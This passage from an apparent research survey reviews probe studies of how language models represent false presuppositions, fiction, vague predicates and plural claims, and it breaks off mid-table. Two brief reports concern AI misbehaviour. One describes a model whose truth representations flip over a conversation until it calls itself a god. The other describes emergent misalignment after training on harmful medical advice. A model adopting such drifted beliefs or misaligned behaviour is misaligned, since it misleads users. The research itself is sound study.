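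A model can object to a false presupposition only if it works out what the sentence presupposes. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with sentences such as "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife". Some formal theories predict that this sentence presupposes only that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife, but people usually conclude that he has a wife either way. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem. Azin and colleagues built about 8,500 sentence pairs, including more complex conditionals than those in earlier test sets such as IMPPRES (2020), and asked four small models whether the second sentence followed from the first.

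Without further training, two of the models gave the human answer for every pair in the original set. But the human answer was always "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have done equally well. The researchers then changed some sentences so that the conclusion no longer followed. For example, "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Titanic again" does not imply that she has watched Star Wars. The models detected these changes only 24 to 52% of the time. They seem to have relied more on the position of words like "again" than on what the sentence presupposed. These experiments did not test how models treat a presupposition they can identify as false.

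### Hidden states that respond to false premises

The best internal evidence comes from Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*. Wagner used 500 questions with false presuppositions and 500 sound ones from CREPE, whose questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The aim was to tell the two groups apart in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing:

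| Source of the signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, mean-difference probe | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| Hidden states, logistic regression | 0.69 to 0.73 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| The words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.49 to 0.58 |

The hidden states contain moderately good information about false premises, and more than the models' answers do. The control for wording makes this more convincing, but a classifier that uses only individual words cannot rule out every difference between the questions. For example, questions with false premises might be less probable as whole sentences.

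Wagner also tested how Llama-3.1-8B responded to 120 questions of each kind. Under an ordinary prompt, it never explicitly challenged a false premise. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner used the probe to decide which questions should get this instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. So the model's hidden states contained some information about premises that it went on to accept, but the model made little use of that information in its ordinary answers. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak presupposition checks make models worse at answering questions in general.

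This signal may partly overlap with a more general one for questions that a model cannot answer. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) reports a direction that separates questions a passage answers from questions it does not. Adding this direction made the models decline almost every question, including ones they could have answered. The direction transferred fairly well to questions that are unanswerable for other reasons, such as being subjective, with F1 scores of 71 to 79% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect). On CREPE the scores were only 59 to 62%. Wagner's probe for unanswerable questions did somewhat better there, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70. Models may therefore represent false presuppositions a little like missing information, but the two representations do not seem to be the same.

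In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave an Italian model, Minerva-7B, falsehoods about 25 facts in five framings. When a question presupposed the falsehood, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model went along with it for 18 facts, compared with one to four in each of the other framings. The paper attributes the difference to presupposition, but the London question asks about population, while the other framings ask for the disputed fact itself. The model may simply be more likely to correct a falsehood when asked about it directly.

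In all 18 cases, the correct answer was still readable in the hidden states. A tool that translates a hidden state into a ranking of words put it in the top ten. The words "capital of France" could bring up "Paris" anyway, so this does not mean that the model had noticed a failed presupposition. Davide and Collovà also took 25 wrong answers from all five framings and removed the direction for the false name, "London" in this example, from the hidden states. This corrected 11 of the answers, while removing a random direction corrected none. They had also trained a linear probe to tell true premises from false ones, with 77% accuracy, but removing its direction corrected none either. The false name therefore affected the answers, but there is no sign that the model used the information the probe had found.

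An earlier study, *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), linked false premises to particular attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The study used questions with a wrong detail, such as one that assumed Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize for 1920 instead of 1921. It included only facts that the model could state when asked directly, yet Llama-2-13b answered 24.3% of the false-premise questions about films correctly.

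To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues masked the wrong detail and saved the output of every attention head. They then reran the original question, replacing one head's output at a time with the saved one, and measured the effect on the correct answer. A few heads in the early layers, which they call "false premise heads", had a large influence. Restricting about 1% of all heads improved accuracy by nearly 20%. Despite their name, false premise heads seem to spread the wrong detail through the model without marking it as wrong, and they might do the same when a sentence states the falsehood outright.

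None of these studies compares hidden states for failed presuppositions with those for plain falsehoods, and perhaps no published study does. Davide and Collovà included both presupposed and openly stated falsehoods in their probe's training data but gave them the same label, so the probe's accuracy does not show whether the model represents the two differently.

### A minimal set for the missing comparison

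The comparison needs true sentences, false sentences and sentences with a failed presupposition that differ as little as possible. The word "stopped" makes this easy. France replaced the franc with the euro, Switzerland still uses the franc, and Japan never did:

| Sentence | Status | Negation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| France stopped using the franc | true | France did not stop using the franc | false |
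| Switzerland stopped using the franc | false | Switzerland did not stop using the franc | true |
| Japan stopped using the franc | presupposition fails | Japan did not stop using the franc | presupposition fails |

Only the country changes, and all three are familiar. Suppose again that hidden states had three numbers, with truths at (1, 0, 0) and falsehoods at (−1, 0, 0), and ignore polarity. The sentences about France and Switzerland would be in the same places under all four arrangements. The sentences about Japan would not:

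| Arrangement | Japan stopped using the franc | Japan did not stop using the franc | Distance from "Switzerland stopped using the franc" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped with falsehoods | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Midway between true and false | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| One direction shared by all gaps | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 2.2 |
| A different direction for each kind | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 2.2 |

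A probe could separate "Japan stopped using the franc" from the true sentence about France in every row, so its success would not show which arrangement the model uses. Comparing false-premise questions only with sound ones has the same weakness. The sentence about Switzerland separates the first row from the rest. The last two rows are identical for these sentences, and telling them apart would require another kind of truth-value gap, such as "The number seven is asleep".

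The negations help test Russell's view. If the model applies "not" to the whole sentence, "Japan did not stop using the franc" should move to (1, 0, 0), and the two sentences about Japan will match the two about Switzerland. If it applies "not" only to "stop", both sentences about Japan should be at (−1, 0, 0). A result such as (−1, 2, 0) for both would fit Seuren's idea of radical falsehood, since the first coordinate would mark them as false and the second would distinguish them from ordinary falsehoods.

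A real experiment would need many more countries. Belgium and Luxembourg also gave up the franc, Liechtenstein and Rwanda still use one, and Mexico and India, like Japan, never did. It would also need two controls. "Japan uses the franc" is plainly false but pairs the same country with the same currency. If a direction also responds to this sentence, it may only be detecting the odd pairing. "Japan never used the franc" is true but depends on the same fact about Japan that makes the presupposition fail.

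If a direction passed these checks, researchers could add it to the model's hidden states for "France stopped using the franc" and ask the model whether the sentence is true. A reply that France still uses the franc would suggest that the direction represents ordinary falsehood. A reply that France never used it would be good evidence that the direction represents a failed presupposition.

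## Statements about fictional people and places

Language models have learned a lot about Sherlock Holmes, although the name refers to nobody. Fiction can therefore help separate truth-value gaps from a lack of information, which invented names like "Staakess" cannot do. But fiction adds a difficulty, because claims about Holmes can also be right or wrong about the stories.

### Three claims about Sherlock Holmes

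Three similar claims need to be kept apart:

- "Holmes lives in Baker Street."
- "In the stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street."
- "Holmes is a fictional character."

"In the stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true, as anyone can check by reading Arthur Conan Doyle. "Holmes is a fictional character" is also true, although it is false within the stories, where he is a real man. Only the plain sentence "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is a good candidate for lacking a truth value, and philosophers have three main views of it.

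In 1978, David Lewis argued that people often leave out "In the stories" when it is obvious, so "Holmes lives in Baker Street" can be short for "In the stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street." Read this way, the sentence is true, and "Holmes lives in Fleet Street" is false. Lewis also explained how something can be true in a story that never mentions it. Roughly, of the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact, we consider those most like the real world. Whatever holds in all of them is true in the story. In the stories, Holmes therefore lives nearer to Paddington station than to Waterloo, because the real Baker Street is nearer to Paddington.

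Nothing in the Sherlock Holmes stories determines Inspector Lestrade's blood type. It is type A in some of the worlds that Lewis's account considers and not in others, so "In the stories, Lestrade has type A blood" and "In the stories, Lestrade does not have type A blood" are both false. Low probe scores for both "Lestrade has type A blood" and its negation would therefore fit Lewis's account as well as they would fit a truth-value gap.

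For Kendall Walton, a story is like a prop in a game of make-believe: readers are supposed to imagine certain things because of what it contains. Someone who says "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is usually joining in the game. Saul Kripke argued that Doyle only pretended to name a person, so the sentence makes only a pretended claim, and there is nothing to be true or false. Kripke also held that fictional characters exist as abstract things created by authors, which explains why "Holmes is a fictional character" is true.

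On Russell's analysis of "the king of France", a sentence about where Holmes lives is false if "Holmes" is short for a description, such as "the detective who lodged with Dr Watson", because nobody fits that description. Someone who agrees with Kripke that fictional characters are abstract things could also call the sentence false, because abstract things do not live anywhere.

| View | Holmes lives in Baker Street | Holmes does not live in Baker Street |
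|---|---|---|
| Short for a claim about the stories (Lewis) | true | false |
| Part of a pretence (Walton, Kripke) | neither | neither |
| Simply false (Russell, with "not" applied to the whole sentence) | false | true |

Only the pretence view clearly produces a truth-value gap, and Marques would say that even this gap is no exception to bivalence, because the speaker has made no claim. Lewis left open whether the sentence is false or lacks a truth value when nobody understands it as being about the stories.

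### Comparing fictional names with invented ones

The main study of fictional statements is by Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. The current version, retitled *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers 21 open models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters. It reuses the true, false and invented statements from the Trilemma study and adds fictional ones:

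| Subject | Example | Main sources | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean | Books, films, television and games | 700 |
| Medicines | The Trump Virus is indicated for the treatment of Xenovirus Takis-B | Lists of fictional drugs and diseases | 804 |
| Words | Snozzberry is a type of berry | Roald Dahl's made-up words, and the languages Dothraki and Na'vi | 2,448 |

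Fictional names may be spelled differently from real ones, so the researchers added a second set of invented names that copy the fictional names' letter patterns. If spelling alone explained the results, this set should produce the same results as the fictional names.

All the fictional statements are labeled "neither", but not every philosopher would accept this. Lewis, for example, would count the sentence about Bikini Bottom as true. Dothraki and Na'vi have real vocabularies, written for a television series and a film, so a claim about what one of their words means may be true on any view of fiction.

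To check familiarity, the researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the names and other key words in a statement. The averages for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B are typical:

| Subject | True | Fictional | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.236 | 0.167 | 0.022 |
| Medicines | 0.378 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Words | 0.104 | 0.033 | 0.003 |

The fictional medicines are not much more predictable than the invented ones, so "familiar" describes them poorly. The figure for cities may also be misleading, because some of the difference in probability could come from real place names. Many fictional places are set in real locations, such as Quahog in Rhode Island, whereas the invented cities are always in invented countries.

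### Relabelling one group as true

Dies and colleagues wanted to know how easily a model's judgments of real truths change when another group of statements counts as true. Their test with probes has three steps:

1. Train a probe to separate true statements from everything else, including the fictional and invented statements. Note which real truths it recognises among statements held out of training.
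2. Move one group, such as the fictional statements, to the "true" side and train the probe again.
3. Count the real truths that the probe recognised before and now misses.

If the probe recognised 80 true statements at first and misses 20 of them after retraining, the loss is 20/80, or 0.25. The probe is a version of the one from the Trilemma study.

The prompt test adds text to the model's prompt instead of retraining the model. The researchers put 100 statements from one group before a question about a true real-world statement, such as whether Surat is in India. The model could answer that the statement was true, false, or neither. A loss occurs when the model answers "true" without the added text but "false" or "neither" with it.

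In a typical model, a list of invented places overturned about half of the correct answers about real cities. The median loss across models was 0.51 with one set of invented names and 0.53 with the other. The two sets had almost the same effect, which suggests that spelling was not the cause. For cities, the median loss was 0.27 with the fictional statements, or 0.17 when the researchers used only those that are true in their stories. The order of the groups stayed largely the same with lists of 20 or 50 statements, and when the researchers used a list of true statements as the baseline instead of no list.

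This is good evidence that unfamiliar text changes a model's answers more than familiar fiction does, but weaker evidence about what the model represents as true. After a hundred claims about unknown places, the model may process the whole text as made up and answer the last question to match. The loss rate also counts "false" and "neither" together, so it doesn't show which answer replaced "true".

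With probes, median losses stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for words. In an earlier version of the paper, which used 16 models, relabelling the invented words as true lost 32.7% of the true statements about words, while relabelling the fictional words lost 4.1%. In the current version, the figures are 4.1% and 4.7% for the two invented sets and 4.2% for the fictional one, so the contrast between invented and fictional words has disappeared.

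The earlier version also reported that, in hidden-state space, fictional statements lie further from true and false statements than invented statements do. This distance might reflect the fictional statements' lack of a truth value, but narrative vocabulary or the mixture of sources could also produce it.

### Why small losses reveal little about fiction

The study included a useful control. The researchers generated random numbers with the same average and spread as real hidden states, and relabelled those as true. Adding up the counts for all 21 models gives these percentages of real truths lost:

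| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 0.8 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 0.9 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Fictional | 2.2 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Fictional, only those true in the story | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Random numbers | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

Relabelling random numbers, which express no claim, caused about as large a loss as relabelling fiction. For cities, relabelling the fictional statements caused a larger loss than relabelling the invented ones, the opposite of the result with prompts. The small losses therefore seem to reflect the probe more than how models represent fiction.

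A simple example shows why. Suppose again that truths are at (1, 0, 0) and falsehoods at (−1, 0, 0), and that researchers relabel the fictional statements as true:

| Position of the fictional statements | What the new probe can do | Real truths lost |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 0), with the falsehoods | It cannot separate fiction from falsehoods, but the truths are still far away | none |
| (0, 0, 0), midway | Lower the threshold, so that fiction falls on the "true" side | none |
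| (0, 2, 0), in a direction of their own | Tilt its direction to (1, 1, 0), which gives truths 1, fiction 2 and falsehoods −1 | none |

We would expect no losses under any of the three arrangements, so finding few losses does not distinguish among them. Losses would be unavoidable for a linear probe if the falsehoods lay between the truths and the fictional statements, for example with fiction at (−3, 0, 0). With thousands of dimensions, though, a probe can usually avoid them.

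### Whether models separate story truths from story falsehoods

If models treat fiction as Lewis does, they should represent "Holmes lives in Baker Street" more like a truth than "Holmes lives in Fleet Street". The relabelling study comes close to testing this. In one condition, the researchers trained the probe to put story truths on the "true" side and story falsehoods on the other. However, they counted only how many real truths the probe stopped classifying as true, and didn't check whether it sorted new fictional statements correctly.

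Word probabilities give weak evidence that the model represents whether a statement is true in a story. In Llama-3.1-8B, the key words in fictional medical statements had an average probability of 0.098 when the statements were true in their source, compared with 0.057 for all fictional medical statements. There was almost no difference for statements about cities and words. The medical result could occur even if the model doesn't represent truth in a story, because names that appear together in a source are easier to predict together.

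A better test would compare Holmes with a real Londoner. Charles Dickens lived in Doughty Street:

| Statement | Lewis | Pretence | Simply false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens lived in Doughty Street | true | true | true |
| Dickens lived in Baker Street | false | false | false |
| Holmes lived in Baker Street | true | neither | false |
| Holmes lived in Doughty Street | false | neither | false |

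If the two statements about Holmes get clearly different truth scores, the result favours Lewis's view. If they get the same score, researchers can compare "Holmes lived in Doughty Street" with "Dickens lived in Baker Street". A difference between those scores would fit the pretence view, unless it only reflects the fact that Holmes is fictional. Researchers can check for this with "Holmes is a fictional character", which is about Holmes but is true.

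"Holmes" and "Baker Street" appear together so often that a probe might respond only to the pairing. Negations help test for this, because "Holmes did not live in Baker Street" contains the same names but is false in the stories.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked nine models, now very old, about 885 statements. One prompt asked whether a statement was true, and another asked whether it was "true in the real world". The researchers expected the same answer to both and judged only two models reasonably consistent. That standard is fair for ordinary facts, but a model that answers "yes" and then "no" about Holmes may have understood the first question as being about the stories.

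### Truth directions follow the surrounding text

A probe that tracked only real-world truth would give a statement the same score regardless of the text before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tests this on Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 to 13 billion parameters by measuring how a hypothesis's score changes when premises are placed before it. In one example, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and they contradict the hypothesis that New York's shortest period of daylight comes in June.

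In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe gave hypotheses an average score of 0.50 when they appeared alone, 0.78 after premises that supported them, and 0.24 after premises that contradicted them. So the truth direction reflected what the text supported, even though the probe was trained without any premises.

The probe also responded to irrelevant text. The dataset's distractor premises, which have no bearing on the hypothesis, shifted the score about 90% as far as the relevant premises did, and strings of random characters shifted it slightly further than the relevant ones. Training with premises roughly halved these errors.

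Schouten and colleagues moved the hidden states of the premises towards "false" in Llama-2-13B. The scores of hypotheses that followed from the premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, while the scores of hypotheses that contradicted them rose. The model therefore seems to use one statement's position on the truth direction to place another. If the same is true of stories, a passage in which Holmes lives in Baker Street could raise the score of "Holmes lives in London" without the model representing either statement as true of the real world.

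A more recent study, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), found even larger changes. It mainly used Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and read the hidden state at "Yes" or "No". A probe trained on general questions should score the right answer above the wrong one. The margin is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's, so it is negative when the probe scores the wrong answer higher.

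A probe might only detect which answer the model is supposed to give. To guard against this, the researchers also trained the probe on an "opposite day" prompt, which tells the model to answer every question wrongly. They then replayed two prewritten conversations. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god.

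The margins for general questions stayed fairly stable, but those for questions about the topic of each conversation became negative. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell, from 78% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. When the model read a debate between two copies of itself, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The consciousness questions are a less clear test because their answers are disputed, but the results from the chakra conversation do not depend on them.

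Stories had a much smaller effect than the conversations. The scores hardly moved after a story about a civilization inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model with the same name became conscious. This suggests that models can keep the contents of a story separate from what they represent as factual, at least when the text is clearly a story. The evidence is limited because there were only two stories, and they differed from the conversations in more than their framing.

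The results do not show that models represent story claims as lacking a truth value. After the story about the sun, the probe still separated right from wrong answers to questions on that topic about as well as before. Those questions were about reality, so the probe should separate the answers however the model represents the truth value of the story's own sentences.

### Whether a model believes what its character says

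Playing a character is another form of pretence, and it also makes lie detectors harder to test. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-8B play ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five typical people from past eras. In the paper, "believe" is shorthand for how a truth probe scores a claim and how the model defends and reasons from it.

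The main comparison is between false claims Darwin would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false claims on similar topics that he would have rejected. If a model fully adopted Darwin's view of the world, only the claims he accepted should move towards "true".

Prompting alone made Llama identify as the character every time. It also generally lowered scores on the truth probe, but scores fell less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for those the character would have rejected. This was true for all 15 characters. The falsehoods still did not score like true statements.

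The researchers also tried training. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones. They also measured how often the model stood by a false claim when a user replied that many experts disagreed. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Change in truth score | Stood by the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper character training, based on a written description of the character's outlook | +0.12 | 62% |
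| Harmful medical advice | +0.28 | 56% |

The last row shows emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. Its score is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, so the rows do not all cover the same claims. Even so, the results suggest that a model can speak fluently as Darwin while its hidden states mostly still represent modern science as true, and that some kinds of training change more than the role the model plays.

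This seems to conflict with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found. They read the hidden state at the model's own "Yes" or "No", while Sturgeon and colleagues read it at the end of a claim in the user's message. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the claim into the model's own reply made little difference. The two studies also used different models, and a long conversation in which the model has already defended a view may influence it more than an instruction to play Darwin. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other.

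Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods that a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. The probe was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. A model could represent "true in the Holmes stories" separately from "true" in the same way. A probe for real-world truth would then give similar scores to "Holmes lives in Baker Street" and "Holmes lives in Fleet Street", even if the model clearly represented the difference between them.

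The accuracy figure needs some caution because a language model wrote the two sets of falsehoods from different instructions, so the outdated theories may simply read differently from the made-up errors. The researchers also prepared statements that are true in the stories of ten fictional characters, including Holmes and Gandalf, but the paper gives no separate results for them. Adding matching statements that are false in those stories would allow a direct test of whether truth in a story has its own direction.

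## Vague claims and plural claims that hold only in part

Vague claims can be hard to judge even when they concern real people and all the relevant facts are available. Égré and Spector point out in *Explaining vague language* (2024) that someone can know Gloria's exact height and still be unsure whether she is tall. Similarly, if three of five patients improved, the plural claim "The patients improved" seems neither true nor false. Researchers can therefore use both kinds of claim to look for truth-value gaps without unfamiliar names or missing facts affecting the results.

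### Borderline cases and the sorites

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Tall" is vague because competent speakers hesitate over a range of heights, while "even" is precise because every whole number is either even or odd. In 1902, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this uncertainty "intrinsic". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it came from unsettled habits of language rather than ignorance of the facts.

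"Tall" also depends on a comparison group, since someone who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player. Even with the group named, "tall for a British man" is still vague because it has borderline cases. If a model's response to "John is tall" is uncertain, the reason may only be the missing comparison group, so experiments on vagueness need to supply one.

Borderline cases lead to an ancient puzzle called the sorites, after the Greek word for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) presents it with grains of wheat, but it works just as well with the heights of British men:

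1. A man who is 2,000 mm tall is tall.
2. If a man of any given height is tall, then a man 1 mm shorter is tall too.
3. So a man of 1,999 mm is tall, and so is a man of 1,998 mm. After 500 steps, a man of 1,500 mm is tall.

The conclusion is plainly false, even though the starting point is true and the rule in line 2 seems right because nobody would notice a difference of 1 mm. By the same reasoning in reverse, we can start from a man of 1,500 mm who is not tall and "prove" that a man of 2,000 mm is not tall either.

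### Four answers to the puzzle

Most philosophers reject line 2, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

In 1975, Kit Fine applied supervaluation to vague words. The meaning of "tall" allows many cut-offs. Suppose that any cut-off from 1,780 to 1,850 mm is acceptable. A man of 1,900 mm is tall on all of them and a man of 1,700 mm on none. A man of 1,815 mm is tall on some but not others, so "He is tall" is neither true nor false. Line 2 is false because at least one step fails on every cut-off. But no single step is false, since different steps fail on different cut-offs. On Fine's theory, it is therefore true that there is a shortest tall height, but not true of any particular height that it is the shortest. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. They also ask why the gap should begin at exactly 1,780 mm, which seems as arbitrary as a single sharp boundary between tall and not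 tall.

Tzouvaras (2026) explains truth-value gaps differently in *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*. On this account, nobody watches a slowly balding man without interruption, and he changes from "not bald" to "bald" while the observer is looking away. Statements about the man lack a truth value during these interruptions, and the resulting logic has the same truth tables as strong Kleene logic.

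Timothy Williamson holds that there is exactly one boundary between tall and not tall, perhaps at 1,823 mm, and that nobody can find it. The boundary depends on how everyone uses the word "tall", in a way too complicated to work out. If the boundary is at 1,823 mm, someone who calls a man of that height tall is right only by luck, because they would probably have said the same about a man 1 mm shorter and been wrong. This view keeps bivalence and classical logic, but even its supporters admit that it is counterintuitive. Language models are trained on far more uses of "tall" than any person encounters, but on Williamson's view this would not be enough to locate the boundary, because nobody knows how use determines it.

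Other philosophers say that truth comes in degrees. Suppose that the truth of "He is tall" falls evenly from 1 at 2,000 mm to 0 at 1,500 mm, so that each millimetre lowers it by 0.002. Under a rule due to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if" statement falls short of full truth by the amount that its second part is less true than its first. Every step of the sorites is then 0.998 true, which is why each seems acceptable, but the losses add up over 500 steps. Critics ask what could make a claim true to degree 0.63 instead of 0.64. They also doubt that all vague claims can be ranked. If one patch of colour is brighter than another but further from pure red, it may be impossible to say which is redder.

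Hans Kamp and Diana Raffman explain the puzzle by shifts in context. When people compare two men whose heights differ by 1 mm, they put both in the same category. But someone who judges a long line of men one by one has to switch from "tall" to "not tall" somewhere. Raffman suggests that after the switch, the last few men they called "tall" seem "not tall" as well, so they never draw a boundary between two neighbours. One objection is that this explains what people say as they go along the line, while the puzzle is about the heights themselves.

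### What each answer predicts inside a model

Suppose that researchers gave a model the sentence "A man who is 1,500 mm tall is tall for a British man", repeated it for every height up to 2,000 mm, and read the hidden state each time. If the model treated "tall" in line with one of the four theories, they might expect these patterns:

| Theory | Pattern | Distinctive sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | A third region between true and false | Borderline claims resemble each other more than they resemble clear ones |
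| Sharp but unknowable boundary | Ordinary uncertainty | Signals for missing information are active near the boundary |
| Degrees of truth | A smooth scale | Scores keep rising through the borderline range, without a signal for missing information |
| Shifting context | A boundary that moves | Scores depend on which heights the text mentioned earlier |

Scores that rise smoothly with height would alone be weak evidence for degrees of truth. A model that assigned equal probability to every cut-off for "tall" from 1,780 to 1,850 mm would give a man of 1,815 mm a 50% chance of being tall, and its scores would rise smoothly across that range. The scores would also rise smoothly if the model had learned what share of people call each height tall.

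Contradictions can help separate these possibilities. If a model represents only uncertainty about where the boundary lies, it should still represent "He is tall and he is not tall" as certainly false. The sentence is also false on Fine's theory. On a common version of the degree theory, "and" takes the smaller of two values, so the sentence is half true when each part is half true. Égré and Spector note that speakers sometimes apply both "tall" and "not tall" to the same borderline case, which makes this prediction less strange.

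Researchers also need to separate borderline cases from missing facts. They could do this by changing the information about a man called Tom:

| Information | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tom is 1,815 mm tall | Tom is tall for a British man | borderline |
| Nobody has measured Tom | Tom is tall for a British man | fact missing |
| Tom is 1,815 mm tall | Tom is over 1,800 mm tall | true |
| Nobody has measured Tom | Tom is over 1,800 mm tall | fact missing |

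A signal for borderline cases should appear only in the first row, and a signal for missing facts only in the second and fourth. If the missing-fact signal also appeared in the first row, the model would be representing vagueness as a kind of ignorance, which is Williamson's view of it.

### Experiments with vague words

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. In the closest behavioural work, models score a statement separately for truth, falsity and indeterminacy, and the three scores need not add up to 1. *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) predicts high truth and moderate indeterminacy scores for the vague claim "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall", and low truth and very high indeterminacy scores for "The number of stars in the universe is even".

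Mason (2026), in *From Scalars to Tensors*, ran a similar test on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3. The three scores added up to 1.38 on average for the vague claim and 1.53 for the unknown one, but these totals do not show which scores differed. Mason also asked the models to list what they could not evaluate and to rate how serious each problem was. One of the five, Mistral Medium 3.1, appears to treat vagueness as a milder problem. Its ratings averaged 0.51 for the vague claim and 0.75 to 0.80 for the other kinds of statement, which included an unknown fact and a paradox.

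The evidence is limited because each model judged only one vague sentence, a few times. The sentence also gives no comparison group, so some of the indeterminacy could come from missing information. Mason concludes that the models distinguish different kinds of statement internally, because they described their difficulties with each kind in almost entirely different words. But the models would need different words to discuss height and stars anyway.

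Other studies suggest that models may be better at ordering things on a scale than at placing them on it. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026), models could order political parties but were bad at placing each one on a scale. Even with credit for near misses, they scored 58.8%, while giving the same answer every time would have scored 80.7%. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how Claude Haiku turned vague words of intensity into numbers. The model kept the rough order but merged finer distinctions. When it was told the system's current settings, they affected its numbers more than the choice of word did. The study had no human baseline, so people might do the same.

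A model that can rank people by height may not have learned where "tall" begins. Its hidden states could then form a smooth scale simply because it never learned a boundary.

Comparisons between models and people give mixed results. *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme, 2021) found that older models differed systematically from people on words like "sunny" and "young", even when their overall accuracy was high. *VAQUUM* (2025) compared how people and models that process images judged whether vague expressions of quantity fit pictures of objects. The models partly matched human judgments, but how closely depended on the testing method.

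The best internal evidence concerns temperature. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) gave six models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters sentences containing temperatures from −20 to 100 °C, then measured the distance between the hidden states for each pair of temperatures and compared these distances with two patterns. In the smooth pattern, distance depends only on the two numbers. The other pattern adds a fixed amount to that distance when one temperature is below about 22 °C and the other is above it, as if the model sorted them into "cold" and "hot".

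The smooth pattern fitted better on average in every model, and the pattern with a jump fitted better in only 6 of the 106 layers compared. The method probably can detect jumps, because when Cacioli tested ordinary numbers, the pattern with a jump between 9 and 10, where a second digit appears, fitted better in all 106 layers. In a separate study of three models, Cacioli (2026) found that the distances between magnitudes mostly follow a smooth, compressed scale, on which equal ratios count as equal distances.

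These results suggest that the models place temperatures on a smooth scale, with no sharp break between cold and hot. But Cacioli did not ask the models to judge whether anything was hot. A model might place 22 °C on a smooth scale and still represent "22 °C is hot" as true, false or neither. Twenty-two degrees is also warm for a winter day and cold for a bath, so there may be no single boundary to find. The comparison also allowed for only one boundary, so it could not have detected a third region between cold and hot, which would have two.

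### Why plural claims seem to have a gap

Plural claims allow a cleaner test than vague ones because researchers can state all the facts and count exactly how many members of a group have a property. Take "The patients improved" after a trial with five patients:

| Patients who improved | The patients improved | The patients didn't improve | All the patients improved | Not all the patients improved |
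|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | true | false | true | false |
| Three | neither | neither | false | true |
| None | false | true | false | true |

Exactly one of "All the patients improved" and its negation is true, however many patients improved. But "The patients improved" and "The patients didn't improve" both seem wrong when only some of them improved. Linguists call this the homogeneity gap because the plural claim has a clear truth value only when the group is uniform.

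Several theories explain how "The patients improved" can be neither true nor false when three of the five patients improved. One is that the sentence presupposes that either all the patients improved or none did, and this presupposition fails in a mixed group. Another applies supervaluation to two readings of "the patients", as "some of the patients" and "all the patients". The sentence is true on the first reading and false on the second, so it is neither true nor false overall. On Bar-Lev's two-valued account, the sentence is false as people usually understand it.

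In ordinary speech, people often accept "The patients improved" when 99 out of 100 did, if the exception does not matter to them. Such exceptions therefore make plural claims somewhat vague too.

### A test of seven models

Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, carried out the main experiment on the plural gap. They wrote 100 scenarios about groups of 4 to 10 people or things, such as five hearts drawn on a card. Each scenario appears in ten versions, which gives 1,000 items:

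| Situation | Statement | Label |
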